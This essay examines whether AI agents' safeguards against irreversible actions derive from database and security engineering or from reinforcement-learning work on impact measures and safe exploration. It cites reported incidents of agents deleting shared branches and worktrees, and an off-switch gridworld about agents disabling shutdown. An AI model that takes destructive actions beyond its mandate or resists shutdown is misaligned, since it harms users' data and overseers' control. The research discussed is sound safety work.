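# Where AI agents' safeguards against irreversible actions came from: software engineering or reinforcement learning theory

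## What are the safeguards, and how can their origin be traced?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, usually over many steps. The tools may include a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a web browser or an API, through which one program sends requests to another. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats such an agent as a software system in which the model makes the decisions and ordinary code around it runs the commands, tracks progress and communicates with outside services. Companies that sell agents now build in safeguards against mistakes that would do lasting damage. Software engineers and reinforcement learning theorists worked on that problem before language-model agents existed, and it is not obvious how much each field contributed to the safeguards.

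An irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup, is one whose effects nobody can undo without unreasonable effort or expense. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by a model to use a tool. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Some 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. These figures are estimates, because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call without seeing the rest of the sequence.

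### One instruction and four safeguards

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scenario adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" in a shared repository, which stores a project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of work within the repository. Programmers using Git, the most common system for managing repositories, keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a server. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern to match the old ones and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

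Undo covers any way of reversing the deletion afterwards. Rollback returns a system to a checkpoint, which is a state saved earlier. If the agent recorded which version of the code each branch pointed to, the user can put the branches back. Without a checkpoint, a compensating action may offset the harm, as a refund offsets a charge. Here, someone might rebuild a lost branch from a colleague's older copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

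A checkpoint can restore only the state it saved. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a programmer describes an agent that deleted a set of working folders. The saved branches survived, but uncommitted edits were lost. Rolling back Git alone is routine, but *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes the harder problem of reverting a whole task. When an agent has edited files, written to a database and called a web service, all of these must return to the same logical point.

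A confirmation prompt would show the user the list of branches and wait for approval before deleting them. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of such prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely. An action classifier is a model that reads the proposed action and allows or blocks it in place of a person. It has been the default on several Claude Code plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive.

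A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and processes that a program can reach. An agent in a sandbox with no route to the server could delete only local branches. The protection depends largely on what the boundary covers. The blogger miclchen points out in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that an agent inside a container (a common kind of sandbox) can still send emails if it is connected to an email account.

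Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. A login that let the agent read the repository and update its own branch, but not delete anyone else's, would stop the command at the server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that systems typically implement this rule through sandboxes, so the two safeguards overlap. The paper also notes that agents make the rule harder to apply. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent receives its task in everyday language, and "clean up old branches" does not specify which permissions the job requires.

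### Two candidate sources

Operations and security engineering keeps computer systems running and limits what faulty or hostile programs can do to them. Its recovery tools developed around databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the development from transactions to sagas, which divide a long operation into smaller transactions, each with a compensating operation. On the security side, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) names a list of principles by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder as the canonical reference. The list includes least privilege and complete mediation, which requires a system to check every attempt to access something.

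Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good outcomes. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task has no reason to avoid side effects, which are changes the task did not require. Researchers responded with impact measures, which penalise an agent according to how much its actions change the world or what can still be achieved in it. One of them, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Under such a penalty, deleting a branch that nobody could restore would reduce the agent's reward. Victoria Krakovna discussed her work on relative reachability in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A related line of research, safe exploration, studies how a learning agent can try new actions without causing damage it cannot recover from.

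According to miclchen, the reinforcement learning work trains agents to prefer reversible actions, while an engineer can arrange the environment so that irreversible actions are impossible or need explicit approval.

### The claim to be tested

Many people who write about agents assume that the safeguards came from engineering. The strong version of this claim is that reinforcement learning theory contributed nothing, so agents would have the same safeguards today if nobody had ever published a paper on impact measures. A single documented case of influence would disprove it. The weak version is that the working mechanisms came from engineering and the theory supplied at most some vocabulary or motivation. Disproving this version would require showing that a working part of a shipped agent came from the theory.

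Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for an engineering origin in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They credit cybersecurity with the principle of least privilege and write that "we can borrow ideas like designing systems so that state-changing actions are reversible" from the study of human-computer interaction. Vanlightly's *Remediation* similarly points agent builders to proven recovery methods from databases and file systems, including backups and logs that record each operation before it happens.

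Both pieces are recommendations. They show that engineering already had suitable designs, but not that agent builders took their safeguards from them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also complicates the choice between two sources, because it credits the idea of using language models to judge proposed actions to technical AI safety research, a field much broader than impact measures and safe exploration. If action classifiers did come from that field, engineering would not be the only source of the safeguards, but that still wouldn't show that impact measures contributed.

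The theory's own literature gives some basis for the weak claim's allowance for vocabulary. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that the research could clarify neighbouring concepts even if nobody used an impact measure. Others on the forum doubted that the measures would work. One contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suspected that they might succeed in toy models but fail in the real world, where negative side effects are too complex to capture. Even a method that performs poorly, however, can change how people think about a problem.

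### Descent and convergence

Resemblance alone does not show which field a safeguard came from. Designers may have taken it from an earlier design (descent), or two fields may have reached similar designs independently (convergence), usually because they faced similar problems. Sagas and relative reachability penalties both reflect a concern with being able to return to an earlier state, and anyone who has lost a file could arrive at that concern unaided. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* predicted that people would probably invent the idea of impact measurement independently a few times as AI grew more powerful.

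Details that the problem does not force on a designer are better evidence of a safeguard's origin. Anyone worried about lost branches will think of saving a copy, but far fewer people would think of comparing the agent's action with a baseline, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and subtracting the difference from a score. If a commercial agent did that, the safeguard would probably have come from impact measures. Registering a separate compensating operation for every step would likewise suggest an origin in sagas, but less strongly, because designers could fairly easily think of that themselves.

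### Five tests of descent

Evidence of where a safeguard came from can include reused components, designers' stated reasons, citations, shared personnel and chronology. Some of these are considerably stronger evidence than others.

Reused components are the firmest evidence of a safeguard's origin. If an agent's undo feature calls Git, then Git supplied that part of the mechanism, whatever the designers had been reading. Anthropic's auto mode, for instance, lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, and the company notes that users can review those edits through version control. But the use of Git doesn't show why the designers wanted an undo feature, since a designer who had just read a paper on relative reachability would probably have used Git too. Looking for reused components also favours engineering, because outsiders can find those parts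 in the product, whereas a penalty applied during training would show only in the model's behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but an outsider cannot tell from the product which research, if any, led to that choice.

Stated reasons are more direct evidence of motive. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agents, describes its reversible execution as an application of database transaction logs and filesystem journaling, a clear statement of descent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) is less clear. It sorts agent actions by reversibility and says its categories "mirror" the saga pattern, which could mean either that they came from it or that they arose independently. Designers may also explain why a feature was needed without saying where the idea came from. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives approval fatigue as a reason for building it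 and draws its examples from the incident log. This explains why the company wanted fewer prompts, but not who first thought of having a model judge the actions. Since people usually write such accounts after the work is done, they may also choose precedents that their readers will recognise.

Citations are easy to over-read as evidence of where a safeguard came from. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers how much particular references had influenced their papers. Of the 17,154 references rated, 54% had minor or very minor influence; the lowest rating meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. Highly cited works were more often influential, but even a reference with 10,000 citations had only about a one in five chance of having had a major influence. So when Waghmare and Sufi cite both relative reachability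 and a saga-based system as precedents, this shows that they knew of both traditions, but not that either shaped their design.

Missing citations are also weak evidence. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) compared the influences on a set of papers with their bibliographies and found that very little of the influence appeared there. Omissions from product announcements are even weaker evidence, because announcements rarely cite anything. Anthropic's post on auto mode has no bibliography and cites neither impact measures nor Saltzer and Schroeder, so the omission counts equally against both candidate origins. An omission means more in a research paper that reviews its predecessors at length, because leaving out a whole field is more likely to be deliberate.

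People who worked on both the theory and the safeguards could have carried ideas from one to the other. If someone published on impact measures and later helped design an agent's permission system, at least one of its designers knew the theory. Acknowledgements are a practical place to start looking for such overlap, and the auto mode post thanks ten people by name. Even a clear overlap wouldn't prove influence, since researchers change subjects and large companies employ people who never work together. Engineers can also read papers by people they have never met, so a lack of overlap wouldn't rule influence out.

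Dates are most useful for ruling out possible origins. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas in 1987, and the main papers on impact measures appeared about three decades later, so rollback cannot have begun in reinforcement learning research. That research could still have reminded an agent builder that rollback mattered. Both bodies of work predate today's agents, so both remain possible influences on them.

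How much a lack of visible influence shows also depends on how old the research is. The US Department of Defense attempted this kind of tracing on a large scale in *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Its teams examined twenty weapon systems and pieces of major equipment, looked for technology that the predecessors had lacked, and traced it back to 710 research and development events. Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to appear in a system. Some results of undirected research took 20 years or more, and the study was likely to miss these because it looked back only as far as the end of the Second World War. The teams also did not study how basic research educates people who later become inventors, a limitation noted in the preface. Relative reachability was less than a decade old in 2026. Software moves faster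 than missile programmes, so the nine-year figure does not transfer directly, but a theory this young could still find uses that no search of current products would detect.

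## What did reinforcement learning research propose?

### A file-deleting software agent in 1994

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape. The paper comes from classical planning, a branch of AI separate from reinforcement learning. A classical planner uses a list of actions with known effects to search for a sequence that reaches its goal, and it does not learn from rewards.

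Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to such a planner. A "dont-disturb" constraint specifies a condition that no action may make false. In their example, each file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. A "restore" constraint lets the agent make a condition false temporarily, as long as it restores the condition by the end if it can. An agent might uncompress old mail files to search them, then compress them again. The dont-disturb constraints override the user's order, and the order overrides the restore constraints. Both kinds apply relative to the state of things when the agent receives its order, so the agent need not clean up a mess that was already there.

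The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose that it is considering a command to delete a file called paper.tex, which has no copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner four ways to deal with the conflict:

- ignore it, if the file was already missing at the start;
- prevent the harmful effect, if the command deletes the file only under certain conditions;
- satisfy the constraint another way, by copying the file to tape;
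- reject the command and look for a different plan.

Here the file exists and the command would certainly delete it, so the planner must either make a backup or leave the file alone.

Almost three decades before companies sold language-model agents, an AI paper had therefore described an agent that backs up a file before deleting it. But some of what Weld and Etzioni described already existed in computer systems. They observed that cleaning up is often easy for a software agent because many commands, such as compressing a file, have an inverse. They cited the message "Do you really want to delete all your files?" as a primitive safeguard that many systems had. They also suspected that an agent that kept protecting users from themselves would be extremely annoying.

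Their planner assumed that it had complete and correct information about the starting situation, that every action had predictable effects, and that nobody else would change anything while the agent worked. Somebody also had to write the constraints. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) cited the 1994 paper as an example of an approach that takes a lot of labour, breaks easily and is unlikely to work across many tasks. They wanted a general rule against side effects, so that nobody had to spell them out case by case.

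### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Leike and his colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a set of small test worlds called gridworlds. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent occupies one cell. A state is a full description of the situation, including the positions of the agent and any boxes. An action is a move up, down, left or right. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. In these worlds it loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The agent tries actions over many runs, called episodes, and gradually adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. The world returns to its starting arrangement after every episode.

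Many of these agents learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If moving down leads to the goal in five steps, its Q-value is 50 − 5 = 45. If moving left takes seven steps, its Q-value is 43, so the agent moves down. Researchers usually discount later rewards too, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, for each step of delay.

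In one of the test worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The reward does not depend on the box, so an ordinary agent takes the short route. Leike and colleagues also scored the agent on a hidden measure that deducts 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. The two standard learning agents they tested became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measures. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had a way to handle a goal that its reward left out.

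### The side-effects problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had described this problem a year earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as one of five that they thought researchers could already work on. Their example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot could damage.

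"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that a general solution might be possible because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. The paper's most direct proposal was an impact measure, or "impact regularizer", that penalizes changes to the environment, but it also described several difficulties. If the penalty measures the distance between the present state and the starting state, the robot will resist every change, including natural ones and those that people make. Comparing the present with what would have happened had the robot done nothing avoids this problem, but "nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan, for example, might count as a constant feature of the room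 or as an endless series of changes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising influence, so that a robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, measures how precisely an agent can control its future state, so it can underrate large effects. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A robot penalised for empowerment might also break a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

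### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the design of an impact measure into two choices. One is the baseline, the state with which the measure compares the current one. The other is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the two into a number. At every step the agent receives:

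task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and her colleagues preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty is small enough that the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

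The deviation measure is based on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x → y), is the expected value of γ^N under the best available policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.99³, or about 0.97, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps has no effect, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

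An obvious penalty is 1 − R(current → baseline), known as unreachability, which is large when the agent cannot get back. Its weakness is that any irreversible action brings it to its maximum of 1. Breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and her colleagues therefore measured how many other states the agent had put out of reach:

relative reachability penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0)

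For every state s, the formula compares how reachable s would have been from the baseline with how reachable it is now. It counts any gain as zero and averages the losses over all states.

A small example shows the difference. An otherwise empty room has three rows and four columns, with a crate in the second cell of the middle row. The crate can stand in any of 12 cells and the agent in any of the other 11, so there are 132 states. The agent can push the crate but not pull it. With γ set to 1, each state is either reachable (1) or not (0). Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the baseline is the starting state.

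| Where the crate ends up | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell to the right, clear of the walls | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the bottom wall, next to the corner | 44 | 1 | 0.67 |
| In the bottom-left corner | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |

A crate against the bottom wall can slide along it, but the agent can't get underneath to push it back up. The crate then has four possible positions and the agent has 11, so 44 of the 132 states remain reachable and the penalty is (132 − 44) / 132 = 0.67. A crate in the corner can't be moved at all, so only the agent's 11 positions remain and the penalty rises to (132 − 11) / 132 = 0.92. Unreachability gives the same penalty in both cases.

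In DeepMind's more cramped box world, the unreachability penalty fails. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting state. Every route past the box therefore receives the maximum penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid pushing the box into the corner.

### Three baselines

The choice of baseline made no difference in the empty room, but it matters when the environment changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to show how.

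In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal, and it can do so without touching the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, however, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The researchers called this interference.

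The inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop them. But this baseline fails in the second world, where the belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step because the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior known as offsetting.

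Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and her colleagues adopted in a modified form. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did until then but skipped that action. Each effect is therefore penalized only once. In the room above, the penalty for pushing the crate against the wall is 0.67. Pushing it on into the corner reduces the reachable states from 44 to 11 and adds 33/132, or 0.25, for a total of 0.92. If the route through the corner saves two steps, worth 2 points, β has to be at least about 2.2 for the agent to prefer the longer route.

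An action can also cause damage later. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the damage is part of the new baseline. Both groups addressed this with rollouts. They simulated what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more, and compared that with what would happen if it did nothing at all.

Krakovna and her colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure with a simple learning agent, over 10,000 episodes and 20 repetitions of each setting. They tuned β, the weight on the penalty, separately for each penalty in each world. With the stepwise baseline, the agent avoided interference, offsetting and pushing the box into the corner when the penalty used either relative reachability or attainable utility, the measure Turner and his colleagues had proposed. When the penalty used unreachability, the agent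 pushed the box into the corner under every baseline.

The researchers presented the gridworlds as a proof of concept. Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger environments, and the experiments used a perfect simulator to predict the outcome of doing nothing. Doing nothing can also cause harm. While a car is on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would add nothing to the penalty.

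Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) used the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries. Its owner would like it to close the door again. Reversing a change from long ago is riskier, because other people may have made decisions based on it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and his colleagues started from the premise that designers make mistakes and correct them. If a factory robot has the wrong reward, its designers can replace the reward, but they can't undo the destruction of expensive machinery. The robot should therefore keep its ability to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has yet told it what that goal is. The researchers proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), in which the agent preserves its ability to pursue many other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with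 every goal that involves vases. They expected that preserving the ability to pursue many goals would often protect the right one too.

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, each of which stands for a possible goal, and the agent learns Q-values for all of them. The penalty for an action is the total change in these Q-values compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

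The size of Q-values is arbitrary, so the penalty needs scaling. In the main version the agent divides it by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing:

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(do nothing)

The number λ has the same role as β in relative reachability.

Suppose the crate is against the bottom wall next to the corner, with the agent on its other side. The three auxiliary goals are to keep the crate where it is, to get it into the corner, and to have the agent at the top of the room. Say their Q-values for doing nothing are 8, 5 and 7. Pushing the crate into the corner changes them to 0, 7 and 7, so the penalty is 8 + 2 + 0 = 10. Dividing by 20, the sum of the do-nothing values, scales it to 0.5. With λ at 0.67, the default used by Turner and his colleagues, the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.34. If the agent steps upwards instead, the values might become 8,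 4 and 8. The scaled penalty is then 0.1, which lowers the reward by about 0.07.

AUP also penalised the agent for making the corner goal easier to achieve, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it for doing so.

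The formula also shows why the agent never finishes the task in the gridworlds if λ is greater than 1. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing else. Every auxiliary value falls to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ, which is negative.

Turner and his colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with a side effect that the reward did not cover. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, usually 30. One version of AUP learned only from experience. Another had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead, as did the relative reachability agent.

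| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP, no model | AUP, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling an off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
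| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world, although none of them specified what counted as a side effect. This supports the idea that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is linked to its ability to achieve many others. The table is weaker evidence that AUP is a better measure than relative reachability, because the relative reachability agent used the older inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and his colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains too. The version of AUP without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead, which made disabling the switch look almost harmless.

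In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used worlds far larger than the earlier grids. The levels were randomly generated and based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent preserved its ability to pursue just one randomly generated auxiliary reward. It completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. The worlds were still simulations with a fixed set of moves.

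By 2023, one proposal had come closer to the form of today's action classifiers. Naiff and Goel suggested that people rate the impact of a model's actions and developers train on those ratings, for example by building a separate impact classifier. Other researchers, working outside impact measures, had already trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries.

### Safe exploration

Impact measures deal with an agent whose reward is incomplete, while safe exploration deals with the danger of learning itself, since even an agent with a good reward might destroy itself early in training. Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often handled this with hand-written rules, such as one that made a robot helicopter override its learned behaviour and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. They thought this worked only while the designers could foresee everything that might go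 wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed some remedies that look much like the safeguards on today's agents. One was to check risky actions with a person. The paper warned that an agent might need too many checks, or need them too quickly, for people to keep up, so it would have to judge which actions to ask about. The paper also suggested a sandbox to keep an agent from tampering with its own reward, and credited the approach to computer security, so in this case the theory took the idea from engineering.

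#### Staying where return is possible

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most exploration methods assumed an agent could always get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a helicopter that has crashed. They defined safety as the ability to return home. An exploration plan is safe at level δ if, when the agent is recalled at an unpredictable moment, some way of returning would get it home with a probability of at least δ, averaged over everything the agent believes might be true of the world.

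The same return plan must work for every possibility. If the agent knows that a way back exists but not whether it is to the left or the right, going ahead is unsafe. Safety also depends on the whole plan rather than on individual places, since a place that is safe to visit once may be dangerous to visit repeatedly.

Deciding whether any such plan exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

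1. Update the agent's beliefs with what it has just observed.
2. Find the best way home and calculate, for every state, a cautious lower estimate of the chance of getting back.
3. Choose the plan that promises to reveal the most, among those whose estimated chance of return is at least δ.
4. Take one action and start again.

They tested it on real elevation data from an area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The simulated rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. The unsafe explorer soon got stuck in one. In 15,000 steps, it reduced uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 on the researchers' scale. The safe explorer achieved 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70, because it avoided getting stuck and could keep exploring. On a map of 50 by 100 cells, planning took about six seconds per step with δ at 0.98,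 compared with less than two for the unsafe method.

#### Learning to reset

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. Their agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, alongside a reset policy, which tries to return to the starting situation.

The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy. Before the agent takes an action proposed by the forward policy, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If a successful reset is worth 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the estimated probability that the agent can get back. When the value falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. The researchers called this an early abort. As the reset policy improves, more actions meet the threshold and the agent can explore further.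 If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent requests a hard reset, in which a person restores the scene.

In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% and did not lengthen training. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the agent eventually earned the same reward as an ordinary agent while needing half as many hard resets. In another task, where a simulated cheetah could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. The agent still had to make some mistakes, because it could learn to avoid a danger only after experiencing that danger or a similar one. It also treated all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot had broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

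*Leave no Trace* is the closest of these methods to a modern permission check, because it reviews each action before it runs and can block it. But the review relies on a learned estimate of whether the agent itself can undo the action, and that estimate is least reliable where nothing can be undone. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested the method and several others in simulated environments that became progressively less reversible. All the methods designed to work without resets or to explore safely got trapped, while ordinary agents that were reset externally after each episode kept learning steadily. That result favours restore mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's own skill, such as rollback to a checkpoint.

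#### Judging reversibility from the order of events

Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* pointed out that an agent with no model of its environment has little basis for deciding whether an action is reversible. In 2021, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues proposed a way to learn this from experience alone in *There Is No Turning Back*. If two events always happen in the same order, something irreversible probably happens between them. Anyone can put photographs of a whole vase and a broken one in order, but photographs of an open door and a closed one could have been taken in either order.

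The method works as follows. The agent records what happens as it acts, then picks pairs of states that occurred fairly close together in time. For a given pair it works out how often the second state came after the first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) sets out the formula:

precedence = (times the second state came after the first) / (times both appeared, in either order)

A precedence near 1 suggests that the change is irreversible. If the broken vase came later in all 50 recorded pairs, for example, the precedence is 1. A precedence near 0.5 suggests that the change can go both ways, as when the open door came later in 26 of 50 pairs, which gives 0.52. To score an action, the agent averages the precedence over the states the action might lead to.

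In practice the agent trains a neural network to make this judgement, because it rarely sees exactly the same state twice. *When to Ask for Help* describes the network as a classifier that predicts whether a transition is more likely than its reverse. Grinsztajn and his colleagues used it to discourage irreversible actions during exploration and to filter them out when the agent acts. They tested it in settings that included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

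The estimate depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the records. If the agent never closed doors, opening one will look irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents a related system, PAINT, which trains its own reversibility classifier and uses it to check whether the agent is already in a state it cannot recover from.

### What each method needs

All of these methods depend on information that somebody has to supply or the agent has to learn.

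| Method | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Planning with constraints (Weld and Etzioni) | A written list of constraints; a complete description of the starting situation; the exact effects of every action |
| Relative reachability | A task reward; a baseline and a way to predict it; the reachability of every state from every other; a value for β |
| AUP | A task reward; an action that counts as doing nothing; auxiliary rewards and their learned Q-values; a value for λ; a model of the world to catch delayed effects |
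| Exploration with guaranteed return (Moldovan and Abbeel) | A home state; probabilities for the different ways the world might work; a measure of what is worth exploring; a safety level δ |
| Learned resets (Eysenbach and colleagues) | A task reward; a reward for returning to the start; a way to recognise a successful reset; an abort threshold; someone to carry out hard resets |
| Reversibility from the order of events (Grinsztajn and colleagues) | Many recorded sequences of the agent's own experience; a limit on how far apart in time two states may be |

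## Where did undo and rollback come from?

### Database transactions

Database engineers developed rollback so that a failure partway through a transaction would not leave records half changed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) compared a transaction to a contract, which the parties can negotiate freely because nothing binds them until they sign. Committing a program's changes is the equivalent of signing. If the program aborts instead, the system undoes all of its changes.

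Suppose a program is moving $100 from account A, which holds $500, to account B. Before the database changes a balance, it records the old value in a file called a log, so it logs A's $500 before reducing the balance to $400. Account B turns out to be closed, so the program aborts the transfer. The database then works back through the log and restores the $500. Nobody else has seen the $400 balance, because the database hides unfinished changes from other users.

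In *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983), Haerder and Reuter explained why the hiding matters. If other people had already made decisions based on the $400, they might have to throw away their work too. Haerder and Reuter called this property isolation and grouped it with three others under the acronym ACID: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the database's own rules still hold) and durability (committed changes survive later failures). They also described save points, which serve the same purpose as an agent's checkpoints by letting a program go back to an intermediate stage of a transaction instead of its beginning.

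Gray expected people's mistakes to cause many of the aborts. He wrote that even with very careful management, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error. A program could abort whenever its input looked wrong, with no extra overhead, since the database could already undo its work. Rollback is well suited to language models because it works without identifying the cause of a mistake, and nobody can list their errors in advance.

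Gray also divided actions into three kinds. Some, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo others, such as ordinary database changes, if the transaction aborts. The rest, which he called real actions, are permanent. His examples were operating a cash dispenser and moving the wings of an aircraft. In Gray's scheme, designers decide in advance whether each type of action is reversible, whereas several of the reinforcement learning methods have to estimate it.

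A committed transaction is permanent, so the only way to correct it is to make another transaction that offsets it. For example, if a company underpays someone, it makes a second payment. Gray called this a compensating transaction. He noted that accountants had long corrected entries in their books the same way, by adding a new entry and never altering the original.

### Sagas and a three-step task

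A database transaction that lasts for hours or days locks the records it is using and delays everyone else who needs them. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) avoided this by splitting the long transaction into a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that each commit as soon as they finish. The database guarantees that either the whole saga succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the part that was completed.

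Each time a step succeeds, the system stores the action that would compensate for it. If every step succeeds, it discards the stored actions. If a step fails, it runs them, usually in reverse order. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, gave the example of an online bookshop that reduces its stock count, packs the books and then fails to arrange a courier. The shop has to unpack the books before it adds them back to the count, because if it restored the count first and the unpacking then failed, the count would be wrong.

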